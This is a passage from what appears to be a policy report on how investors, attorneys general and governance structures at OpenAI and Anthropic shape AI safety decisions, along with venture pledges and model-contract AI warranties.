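OpenAI's capped-profit structure put some investors off. In May 2025, its lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the company's unusual governance. They were responding to non-profits, labour leaders and foundations that had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since a round can fill up without the investors who refuse.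 But OpenAI was defending its plan to change the structure and had a reason to stress the refusals.

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Press reports at the time said that investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, committed more money and set a shorter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion and supply $30 billion of that itself. SoftBank could cut its commitment if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* put the possible cut at up to $10 billion.

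SoftBank could easily enforce this condition because it had not yet paid all the money, and anyone could see whether OpenAI had restructured by the deadline. An equally clear safety milestone would work the same way.

SoftBank's deadline also gave bargaining power to everyone else whose agreement OpenAI needed. Microsoft could expect concessions in return for a quick answer, and it obtained the expert panel and the longer licence in its negotiations with OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were reviewing the plan, could threaten OpenAI with a delay that would cost it billions.

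SoftBank does not seem to have cared much who controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. When OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, SoftBank said on an earnings call that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". SoftBank could still expect ordinary shares without a profit cap.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, ahead of both deadlines. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Investors exchanged their capped interests for stock. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept around a quarter of the company. SoftBank paid the rest of its $30 billion in December.

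### Amazon's $35 billion

OpenAI's next round was almost three times as large. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and SoftBank and the chip maker Nvidia $30 billion each. Together the three would get about 13% of the company.

According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon had to pay the first $15 billion of its investment in OpenAI on 31 March, subject to the usual closing conditions. It could buy the other $35 billion of shares whenever it chose, but had to buy all of them if OpenAI met specified milestones or listed its shares in the United States. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reported that it would also end if the two companies' cloud partnership ended.

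Amazon blacked out the milestones in the published contract. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* cites an earlier report by The Information that the conditions could include OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Altman denied the AGI condition and said OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when AGI is achieved.

The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), lists the other conditions Amazon's payment depended on. OpenAI's representations had to be accurate, it had to have kept its covenants, and its chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify both. OpenAI could not be insolvent or have agreed to sell itself, and regulators had to have given any approvals the purchase needed. None of the legible conditions concerns the safety of OpenAI's models.

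The parts that Amazon withheld could still contain a safety term. Amazon blacked out one condition headed "Specified Event(s)" and two about commercial agreements, and it did not attach the share purchase agreement or the investment letter, which contain OpenAI's covenants. Amazon stated that the missing text was not material, but this is weak evidence against a safety term because it also left out the milestone that could oblige it to pay $35 billion.

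Amazon and OpenAI could each ask a court to order the other to perform their share sale contract. Both gave up the right to argue that such an order was inappropriate, and the contract's limit on damages did not restrict such orders. A safety covenant would need the same remedy, because damages for breaking one would be worth little. OpenAI agreed to this remedy in a share sale, so it is not too unusual or harsh for a leading developer to accept.

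Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July 2026. TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news brief on Amazon's quarterly accounts, reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the conditional money in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion afterwards. The partial payment suggests that Amazon chose to invest early, since a milestone or a listing would normally have required it to invest the whole conditional amount at once. Whatever the reason, OpenAI had no remaining conditions to meet to receive the money.

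### Where OpenAI stood in December 2026

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" given the concerns about safety and said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list. Amazon's early payment probably made waiting easier.

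Investors were becoming less eager too. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hoped in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It then cut its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time to commit. The Financial Times reported that it had secured about $11 billion, though in November *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) had relayed a figure of $15 billion from CNBC. OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027.

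A developer that struggles to fill a funding round has no good alternative offer, so this round was a good opportunity for investors to ask OpenAI for a safety condition. Their reported objections were about the valuation and how much cash OpenAI needs. They got a price at least $150 billion lower than OpenAI had wanted, and no safety condition from the round has become public.

### What the attorneys general obtained

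OpenAI could not restructure in 2025 without risk if the attorney general of either Delaware or California opposed it. Its non-profit is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters and holds charitable assets in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". She began her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control.

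The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring, sets out the terms most fully. Its main safety terms concern the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the non-profit's board. The committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also had to sign an internal contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions.

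The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues. The committee's chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, so Microsoft cannot choose one, even though it owns slightly more of the company than the non-profit does. The non-profit also has vetoes that resemble an investor's protective provisions. The company needs the non-profit's written approval to change the mission, sell itself, or create shares that can vote for directors.

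Bonta obtained ways to check on all this. The non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. A notice that leaves out important facts does not count. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction at the non-profit's expense, and senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. A San Francisco court will settle disputes.

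Much of this preserved arrangements that OpenAI already had but could have lost in the restructuring. Its board had given the committee its powers in September 2024, and the approval right was meant to match existing practice. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, had doubted whether even the non-profit would keep its original mission. It called the condition that the company write that mission into its charter "a critical foundational requirement".

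An important weakness of the terms, compared with the sample safety covenant, is that no test result obliges the committee to halt a release, though it may choose to. No outside evaluator has to examine a model before its release, and the memorandum does not let the attorney general order a halt himself. On risks to teenagers, OpenAI promised only to "continue to undertake measures", a promise it could keep by doing very little.

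The committee's independence is also limited. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can fire it, and the non-profit's board can. All that board's directors except Kolter and one other may also serve on the company's board. The non-profit's board may also give up the special shares on which its control depends. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business.

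### Why investors did not ask for the safety terms

The table lists the conditions in order of date. OpenAI itself wrote the first two, which restricted its investors.

| Author | Subject | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Cap on investors' returns | Returns reach the agreed multiple | OpenAI replaced capped interests with stock in 2025 |
| OpenAI, in its contract with Microsoft | Limit on Microsoft's licence | OpenAI declares AGI | The companies rewrote the clause in 2025 before OpenAI had used it |
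| Investors in the October 2024 round | New corporate structure | No restructuring within two years | OpenAI met the deadline |
| SoftBank, March 2025 | New corporate structure | No restructuring by 31 December 2025 | OpenAI met the deadline and SoftBank paid in full |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Technology rights and cloud purchases | OpenAI needs consent to restructure | Licence through 2032, expert panel on AGI, $250 billion of cloud purchases |
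| Attorneys general, October 2025 | Safety decisions and non-profit control | OpenAI needs them not to object | OpenAI accepted the terms |
| Amazon, February 2026 | Purchase of $35 billion of shares | Undisclosed milestones or a US listing | Amazon paid in full by the end of July 2026 |

The investors asked for things that would make their stakes more valuable or bring them business. SoftBank wanted shares without a cap on returns, and Microsoft and Amazon wanted technology and cloud customers. A power to halt releases would make their stakes less valuable in most years, since it could delay the products that justify the valuation. The attorneys general owned no shares, and their legal task was to protect the charity's purpose.

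The attorneys general also had an advantage over investors because OpenAI could not replace them. If SoftBank asked for too much, OpenAI could look for another investor, but it could not choose a different attorney general of Delaware. A court case could have continued past SoftBank's deadline, so refusing the attorneys general's terms might have been worse for OpenAI than accepting them.

Some investors may not have asked for safety terms because they thought OpenAI's existing committee was enough, or because they left the matter to the officials, whose review was already under way when SoftBank invested. Others may have obtained terms that remain confidential. But OpenAI was willing to reorganise the entire company to meet SoftBank's condition for investing, which leaves little doubt that a large investor could have obtained a safety condition, at least one that placed only a modest burden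 on OpenAI.

Investors in other developers cannot count on attorneys general to do this for them. Jennings and Bonta had power over OpenAI because it began as a charity and wanted to change how it held charitable assets. A developer that started as an ordinary company does not need that kind of permission. For OpenAI, though, the officials' terms may outlast most investors' rights. Covenants in venture deals usually end when the company goes public, but the California memorandum continues until both sides agree in writing to end it.

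## Anthropic: a developer that limits its investors

Anthropic has taken money from many kinds of investors, from Tallinn in 2021 to Qatari and Emirati funds in later rounds, but its founders set up the company to give investors little say. A trust elects most of the directors, and the founders have controlled almost all other stockholder votes since the company's stock market listing in November 2026. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, could push that company to restructure by making their funding conditional on the change.

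### The trust that elects directors

The *Long-Term Benefit Trust* elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original 2023 design. All three advised Anthropic on it as outside lawyers, so they know the mechanics well but are not neutral judges of the idea.

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which at first gave it the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then to three, a majority, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. New investment could therefore make the other stockholders lose their board majority sooner. The board now has seven seats, and Zinner reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

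The trust has five trustees. Anthropic chose the first ones, and the trustees now appoint their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for information and resources, though the company may withhold confidential customer information or refuse a clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major steps. Under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). To stop such a transfer, the trustees would apparently have to rely on the directors they elected.

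In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their task. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of particular people. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's own, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement gives the power to enforce it to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Someone harmed by one of Anthropic's models does not have this power. The design also names no public official to act for such people in the way Delaware's attorney general did at OpenAI.

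### Changing the trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this last route a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. The required majority would grow over time, because Anthropic expected its technology to become more powerful and wanted the commitment to become firmer.

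The lawyers did not publish the percentages. Longterm Wiki, an online database, gives a threshold of 75% of the voting power from September 2023 to November 2025. Its automated check confirmed this only in part, because there was another route through majorities of the founders' and preferred investors' stock. The 75% excluded non-voting preferred stock. This mattered because critics of the trust had worried that Amazon and Google, which both held large stakes, could help vote to remove it. An activist investor could also have bought enough shares to reach the threshold, replaced the management with people who cared only about profit, and sold at a higher price.

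By September 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its charter, and loops found nothing in it that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. If a failsafe still existed, it was in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

### Five classes of stock

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement that American companies must publish before they list their shares. The filing provided for five classes of common stock.

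| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
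| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers stockholder proposals and the three directors whom the trust does not elect. Class F is a single share that keeps 50.1% of this vote however much new stock Anthropic issues. The founders also keep this voting power if they give away most of their stock. Each co-founder has pledged to donate 80%, and Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could donate 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share votes.

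Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the new stock, which was meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann has no part in the founders' share, although the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

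Existing shareholders had to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. This gave those with votes leverage over the founders, much as Microsoft had leverage when OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. They could have asked for a safety condition in return, but none from that vote has become public. Most of them probably wanted the listing to go ahead quickly so they could sell their shares.

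Anthropic (2026) announced that its Class A stock began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November and the sale closed the next day. The public bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock privately at the same price.

### A safety proposal put to the vote

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic must pass an outside test before it releases any new model. Take 10 billion Class A shares as a round figure. The Class F share then carries

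10 billion × 50.1 ÷ 49.9 = 10.04 billion votes

so there are 20.04 billion votes in total. The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion together.

If the founders oppose the test and every other Class A holder supports it, the proposal fails with 41.5% of the vote, 8.32 billion votes to 11.72 billion. The founders would win even without their Class A shares, because the Class F share alone carries more votes than all the Class A stock. Anthropic warned buyers in the S-1 that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

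If the founders disagree, any four of the seven can decide how the Class F share votes. If four support the test, they can pass it by 10.04 billion votes to 10 billion, even if every Class A share opposes it. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, are siblings and would need two other founders to form a majority.

If three founders support the test, three oppose it and one abstains, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders vote 60% in favour, the test passes by 12.02 billion votes to 8.02 billion. This is the only case in which the public decides the result. Even then, the directors could often ignore it, because stockholder proposals at American companies are usually just recommendations.

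Money buys investors little influence. The public paid $93.5 billion at the listing for about 5.6% of the general vote, based on the same round figure. An investor who bought $1 billion of that stock got about 0.06%.

### Who can overrule the trust

The founders' 50.1% does not let them elect the whole board, since the trust fills four seats separately. One of those four needs an additional approval, according to Zinner. The trust's four seats are a majority of the board, but in early October it had left one of them empty for months. Until it filled that seat, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he had no conflict of interest, as loops pointed out.

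Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is probably one of the "limited matters" on which Class E stockholders vote, because Anthropic created that class at the listing and issues it only to staff. The failsafe of 2023 was supposed to protect stockholders in general, but this override protects outside investors much less because they can't start it.

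Employees might use this power for or against the founders. Anthropic's staff could side with Dario Amodei if the trust's directors tried to dismiss him, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman in 2023. They could also refuse to help the founders if they agreed with the trustees that a model was too dangerous to release. In practice, trustees who want to act against the founders need the support of much of the staff.

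### When the founders leave

The Class F share lapses once the founders' voting company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Public stockholders would then decide the general vote, including the election of three directors, but they would not control the board because the trust's Class T stock does not expire. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have gone.

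KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on the S-1, describes a further protection that begins at that point. The board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Seven directors would make two groups of two and one of three. If each group contained one of the stockholders' seats, a hostile buyer would need three annual elections to fill all three, and would still face the trust's four directors. Many companies once used this arrangement to stop takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director each year.

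Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust. If someone who does not share its mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But the new holder could choose directors who interpret those provisions loosely.

### Amazon and Google

According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, before the underwriters bought shares that slightly diluted both stakes. Each stake was worth roughly $200 billion at the offer price. Neither company can use its stock to vote on directors or proposals, except where the law requires a vote. That exception is small because Delaware generally gives a class of stock its own vote only on charter changes that would harm the class's rights or alter its size or the face value of its shares.

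When Amazon or Google sells its Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock becomes Class A and regains its vote. This changes little while the Class F share exists, because all the Class A stock together has 49.9% of the vote. After the Class F share lapses, an activist fund could buy shares from Amazon and gain votes that Amazon never had.

Both companies can still press Anthropic through their contracts. Anthropic depends on them for computing power, and Google may still provide up to $10 billion in conditional financing after its early payment at the listing. A supplier could make a safety test a condition of the next delivery, and Anthropic's share structure would not prevent it. A supplier could just as easily press Anthropic to release a model sooner, so that the revenue could pay the supplier's bills.

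### What earlier investors lost at the listing

Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. They no longer have that right. The general vote now fills three seats, so the founders choose all three directors, and Razavi or any other investor stays on the board only with the founders' support.

Razavi's position came with other powers. Earlier investors received protection against dilution if Anthropic issued certain kinds of new stock without the approval of the preferred investors' director. According to loops, an older version of the charter also required Anthropic to get approval for matters on a confidential list from either that director or 61% of the directors (five on a board of seven). It is unknown whether model releases were ever on the list. Anthropic had dropped the approval rule from its charter by September 2026,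 and its new classes of stock give venture investors no separate vote.

Anthropic also had an investors' rights agreement, the contract in which a safety covenant would normally appear. The agreement was not public in early October. No safety covenant from Anthropic to an investor has become public through the agreement, the S-1 or the S-1's exhibits. Under the NVCA model, any such covenant would have ended before the listing unless it had its own survival clause.

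### Safety and profit in the S-1

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the cover of its S-1 describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public benefit purpose. Anthropic does not promise to put safety before profit. After weighing these interests, directors could delay a profitable model or release a risky one. The California memorandum holds OpenAI's directors to a stricter rule on safety decisions.

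The rest of the filing did not persuade Mowshowitz that Anthropic would sacrifice much for safety. In his reading, the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices to reduce it. Anthropic will accept evaluators who work inside the company, but it will slow down its most advanced work only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors that its plan includes using AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company seeking investors has good reason to sound normal, so the filing may understate what its leaders would do, but it contains no promise that a stockholder could enforce.

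Experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the public benefit duty left Anthropic wide discretion. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that the real test would come when public benefit became costly. Earlier listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little precedent because they are far smaller and do not sell anything comparably dangerous.

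### Does insulation protect safety or the founders?

The argument for insulating Anthropic's board from its stockholders is that they would lose money in a long pause and, if they controlled the board, could replace directors who held back a model. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk as an example. He said the offer was so far above Twitter's estimated value that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh interests besides those of stockholders, and its voting rules make it hard for a buyer to remove them for doing so.

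Insulating a developer from its investors does less to protect it from other commercial pressures. Anthropic had $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing, and it must pay them whoever elects the board. It also competes with developers that may be less careful, and a founder who fears losing to a rival might rush a release even if no shareholder asks for it. Kreps wondered whether companies such as Anthropic would rethink their safeguards as Chinese open models offered users fewer restrictions.

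Critics can also point out that technology founders like this kind of control whether or not they worry about safety. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that such companies had outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, which helps explain why investors accept the terms. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, grants that the structure may protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it concentrates decisions about safety and access in a small group.

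The trust distinguishes Anthropic from an ordinary founder-controlled company, so the argument depends heavily on how independent and expert the trustees are. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees must also tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which Nasdaq's rules allow because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

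The four trustees in office at the time of the S-1 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. They have plenty of experience running or advising large institutions, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and not a safety body. It may be better at noticing that executives are misleading the board than at judging whether a model's test results are alarming.

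It is also unclear whether the directors would make the final decision about a dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that required Anthropic's management to defer to them. The board has a committee on safety and risk, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's equivalent committee has a written power to halt a release. If Anthropic's management ignored the directors, the directors could presumably dismiss the chief executive, but that is a slow and drastic way to stop an imminent release.

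Insulating the founders from investors probably helps safety as long as the founders care more about safety than investors do. Their large planned donations make it somewhat more believable that they do. At the offer price, each founder's Class A stock was worth about $20 billion, so keeping a fifth of it would leave about $4 billion. But if the founders become less careful, stockholders can't correct them. The trustees could, but only if they noticed in time and employees didn't help the founders overrule them.

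### An investor who wants stricter safety

The voting rules shut out funds that want more testing as well as those that want faster releases. A careful investor's money would also make little difference, since another $1 billion would add only about 0.4% to Anthropic's cash after the listing.

Delaware law lets stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over the duty to balance interests if they own at least $2 million of its stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price. The investor would probably lose such a suit, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve. A group of long-standing stockholders might instead sue to enforce the trust, if the 2023 terms still apply. They would have to show that the trustees had failed in their duty, which is much harder than showing that Anthropic had skipped a test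 it had promised an investor it would run.

An investor can also try to persuade the trustees, who can elect directors and remove the ones they elected. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so an investor can't influence them by offering to buy shares or threatening to sell shares. An investor might convince them with a good argument about a dangerous model, but a researcher who owned no stock could make the same argument.

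## Venture funds' pledges and contract terms on responsible AI

The investors in OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated with one company at a time. Venture funds have also tried to set common standards for all the AI companies they back, through a public pledge in 2023 and later through clauses in the template contracts that many of their deals start from. A start-up that later trains dangerous models may well have signed a version of one of these contracts in an early funding round.

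### The 2023 pledge

Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit coalition of investors and technology executives, published voluntary AI commitments for start-ups and investors in November 2023. According to Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023), the coalition's founders were Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst and two former executives of the payments company Stripe. The US Department of Commerce commented on the commitments, and the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, joined the launch in San Francisco. According to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023), 35 investors signed.

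Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture coalition commitments encourage responsible AI development in absence of regulatory guidance* summarises the five commitments as setting up governance processes for AI, being transparent about how systems are built, forecasting risks and benefits, testing products for safety, and continuing to improve them. Government Technology's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing* fairly called them "broad-strokes principles". InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* quotes pledges to "secure organizational buy-in" and to "audit and test to ensure product safety". A start-up could claim to have kept the testing pledge by designing and marking its own test.

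The funds promised even less than the start-ups. Before the launch, Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* reported that under the framework, funds would be asked to consider the commitments during due diligence (the checks an investor makes before buying shares) and to encourage their companies to do the same. A fund could do both and still invest in a company that ignored the advice.

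The signatories and the government also seem to have wanted different things from the pledge. Axios reported that some of the venture capitalists hoped to head off regulation, which they feared would hurt innovation and their returns. A senior Commerce Department official told Axios that the commitments could "serve as a bridge to regulation".

Nobody appears to have published a check on whether the signatories kept the pledge. SoftBank's investment arm signed in 2023, but SoftBank's one prominent condition for funding OpenAI in 2025 concerned corporate structure. General Catalyst, whose managing partner led the pledge, invested in Anthropic's Series H round, and no safety covenant from that round has become public. Neither firm broke the pledge through these deals, because it did not call for any contract terms.

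Other investors opposed the whole idea. A month before the launch, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto in which he described "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" as names for a campaign against technology. Founders who disliked a signatory's questions could therefore seek money from investors who considered such questions harmful.

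Few venture firms routinely asked whether their investments might harm outsiders. Amnesty International examined 50 of the largest firms and three start-up accelerators in 2021. Only one, Atomico in London, had human rights checks that might have met the United Nations' standards for business. In 2023 Amnesty's American branch and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre looked at ten large funds and two accelerators that invested in generative AI, and only one of the twelve reported checking for human rights problems before it invested. These surveys are old, and they covered human rights rather than catastrophic accidents. But a firm with no process for checking who might get hurt is unlikely to ask about the rarest and worst harms.

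### The American model contract

A contract clause can bind a company in a way that a pledge cannot. By April 2024 NVCA had added a clause on generative AI to its model stock purchase agreement, among the representations and warranties on intellectual property. In the October 2024 edition, NVCA prints the clause in square brackets, which mark it as optional. The company guarantees that it

- uses generative AI tools in line with their licences, its other agreements and the law;
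- has not put trade secrets, sensitive personal information or important confidential material into a tool that learns from what its users type;
- has not used the tools to create important intellectual property in a way that it believes would materially affect its ownership.

Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) attributes these terms to investors' fears that staff would leak secrets into chatbots, that companies would be unprepared for new laws, and that a start-up might not own what AI had made for it. An American court had held in 2023 that an AI-generated picture could not be copyrighted, because copyright requires a human author.

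All of these problems would make the investor's shares less valuable. The clause also concerns the tools the company uses, not what its products might do to other people. A developer that had broken no law or agreement could sign it truthfully even if its new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Foley & Lardner says the main additions in October 2025 were guarantees about national security and data security, which investors as well as companies must now give. Its account mentions no guarantee about dangerous models.

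An optional term in the same revision creates a risk for investors who want to pay in stages and withhold money after a failed safety test. If an investor doesn't pay a required instalment, its preferred stock converts into common stock, and it loses the vetoes and financial protections that came with the preferred stock. If the investor and the developer disagree about whether a model passed, the investor has to be confident of winning the dispute before it refuses to pay.

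### The British model contract

The British Private Equity & Venture Capital Association (BVCA), now called UK Private Capital, added AI warranties to its model subscription agreement in February 2025, according to its *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025). Davis Polk's *BVCA updates its model documents* attributes the warranties to the rapid growth in AI start-ups.

The warranties in the BVCA agreement apply to everything a company does with AI, including the products it sells. The company guarantees that it complies with AI legislation and with the licences for its training data, including data it has scraped from websites. It must keep records that would allow it to explain its AI's decisions to a regulator. It also guarantees that it has and follows "appropriate policies and procedures" to ensure that its AI activities have appropriate human oversight and do not give inaccurate,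 biased or unfair results, "pose a risk to any individual", or cause harm.

| | American clause | British clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Generative tools that the company uses | All AI in the company's activities and products |
| Law | Compliance when using the tools | Compliance with AI legislation, with the EU AI Act as an option |
| Data | No confidential material in tools that learn from it | Licences for training data |
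| Intellectual property | Ownership of work made with AI | Left mainly to other warranties |
| Harm to people | Nothing | Policies against bias, risk and harm to individuals |
| Catastrophic risk | Nothing | Not named, but the wording could include it |

Neither contract mentions catastrophic risk, but an investor could argue that the British one covers it, because a model that could help kill thousands of people poses a risk to each of them. The optional reference to the EU AI Act could also cover it, since the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If such a developer signed a contract that included the reference, it would be guaranteeing to its investors that it obeyed those rules.

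The guarantee about harm is weaker than it looks because it covers the company's policies, not its models. Orrick's *Part 1* (2026), a guide by a law firm that helped to draft the British documents, describes them as requiring that AI systems "do not pose a risk or cause harm". But the contract's wording lets a company argue that its procedures were appropriate even though they failed. A company that took the wording literally would struggle to sign, since every language model sometimes gives inaccurate results.

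In practice a developer would sign the warranties and list its exceptions in a disclosure letter, which may be the most useful part for safety. The BVCA warranties are meant to produce detailed disclosure, so a company cannot treat every document it has shown investors as disclosed. A developer that knew its model had failed a test for dangerous abilities would have to tell investors before they paid, or risk a claim later. The investors could then decline to invest or ask for a safety condition.

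### What an investor can do about a false guarantee

An investor who discovers after signing that a British AI warranty was false can normally claim only damages, and would have to prove a loss. The contract limits the investor to a claim for breach of contract, and its clause on injunctions does not cover warranty claims, so the investor could not use that clause to stop a release.

A successful claim can also hurt the investor who brings it. If the company pays $10 million in damages to an investor who owns 10% of it, the investor's shares lose about $1 million in value, and the company has less money to fix the problem. Marriott Harrison's *BVCA model documents for early stage investments updated* (2023) noted that the drafters had removed the minimum size for warranty claims because such claims "remain uncommon".

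People harmed by the company's AI cannot enforce the guarantee, because the British agreement gives no rights to anyone who is not a party to it. They would have to sue under the general law, whatever the company had promised its investors about risk to individuals.

Founders' lawyers are also likely to weaken these clauses in negotiations. Orrick's *Part 2* (2026) advises German founders to negotiate the model warranties because they reflect what investors want and are too extensive. The British text includes an easy concession in brackets, which limits the guarantee of legal compliance to what the company is aware of. Orrick considers the American clause stricter because it has little room for such limits, although its guarantee about ownership depends on what the company "believes". Orrick lists the risks behind both sets of warranties as privacy, cybersecurity, intellectual property and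 fairness.

### The theory that investors will price AI risk

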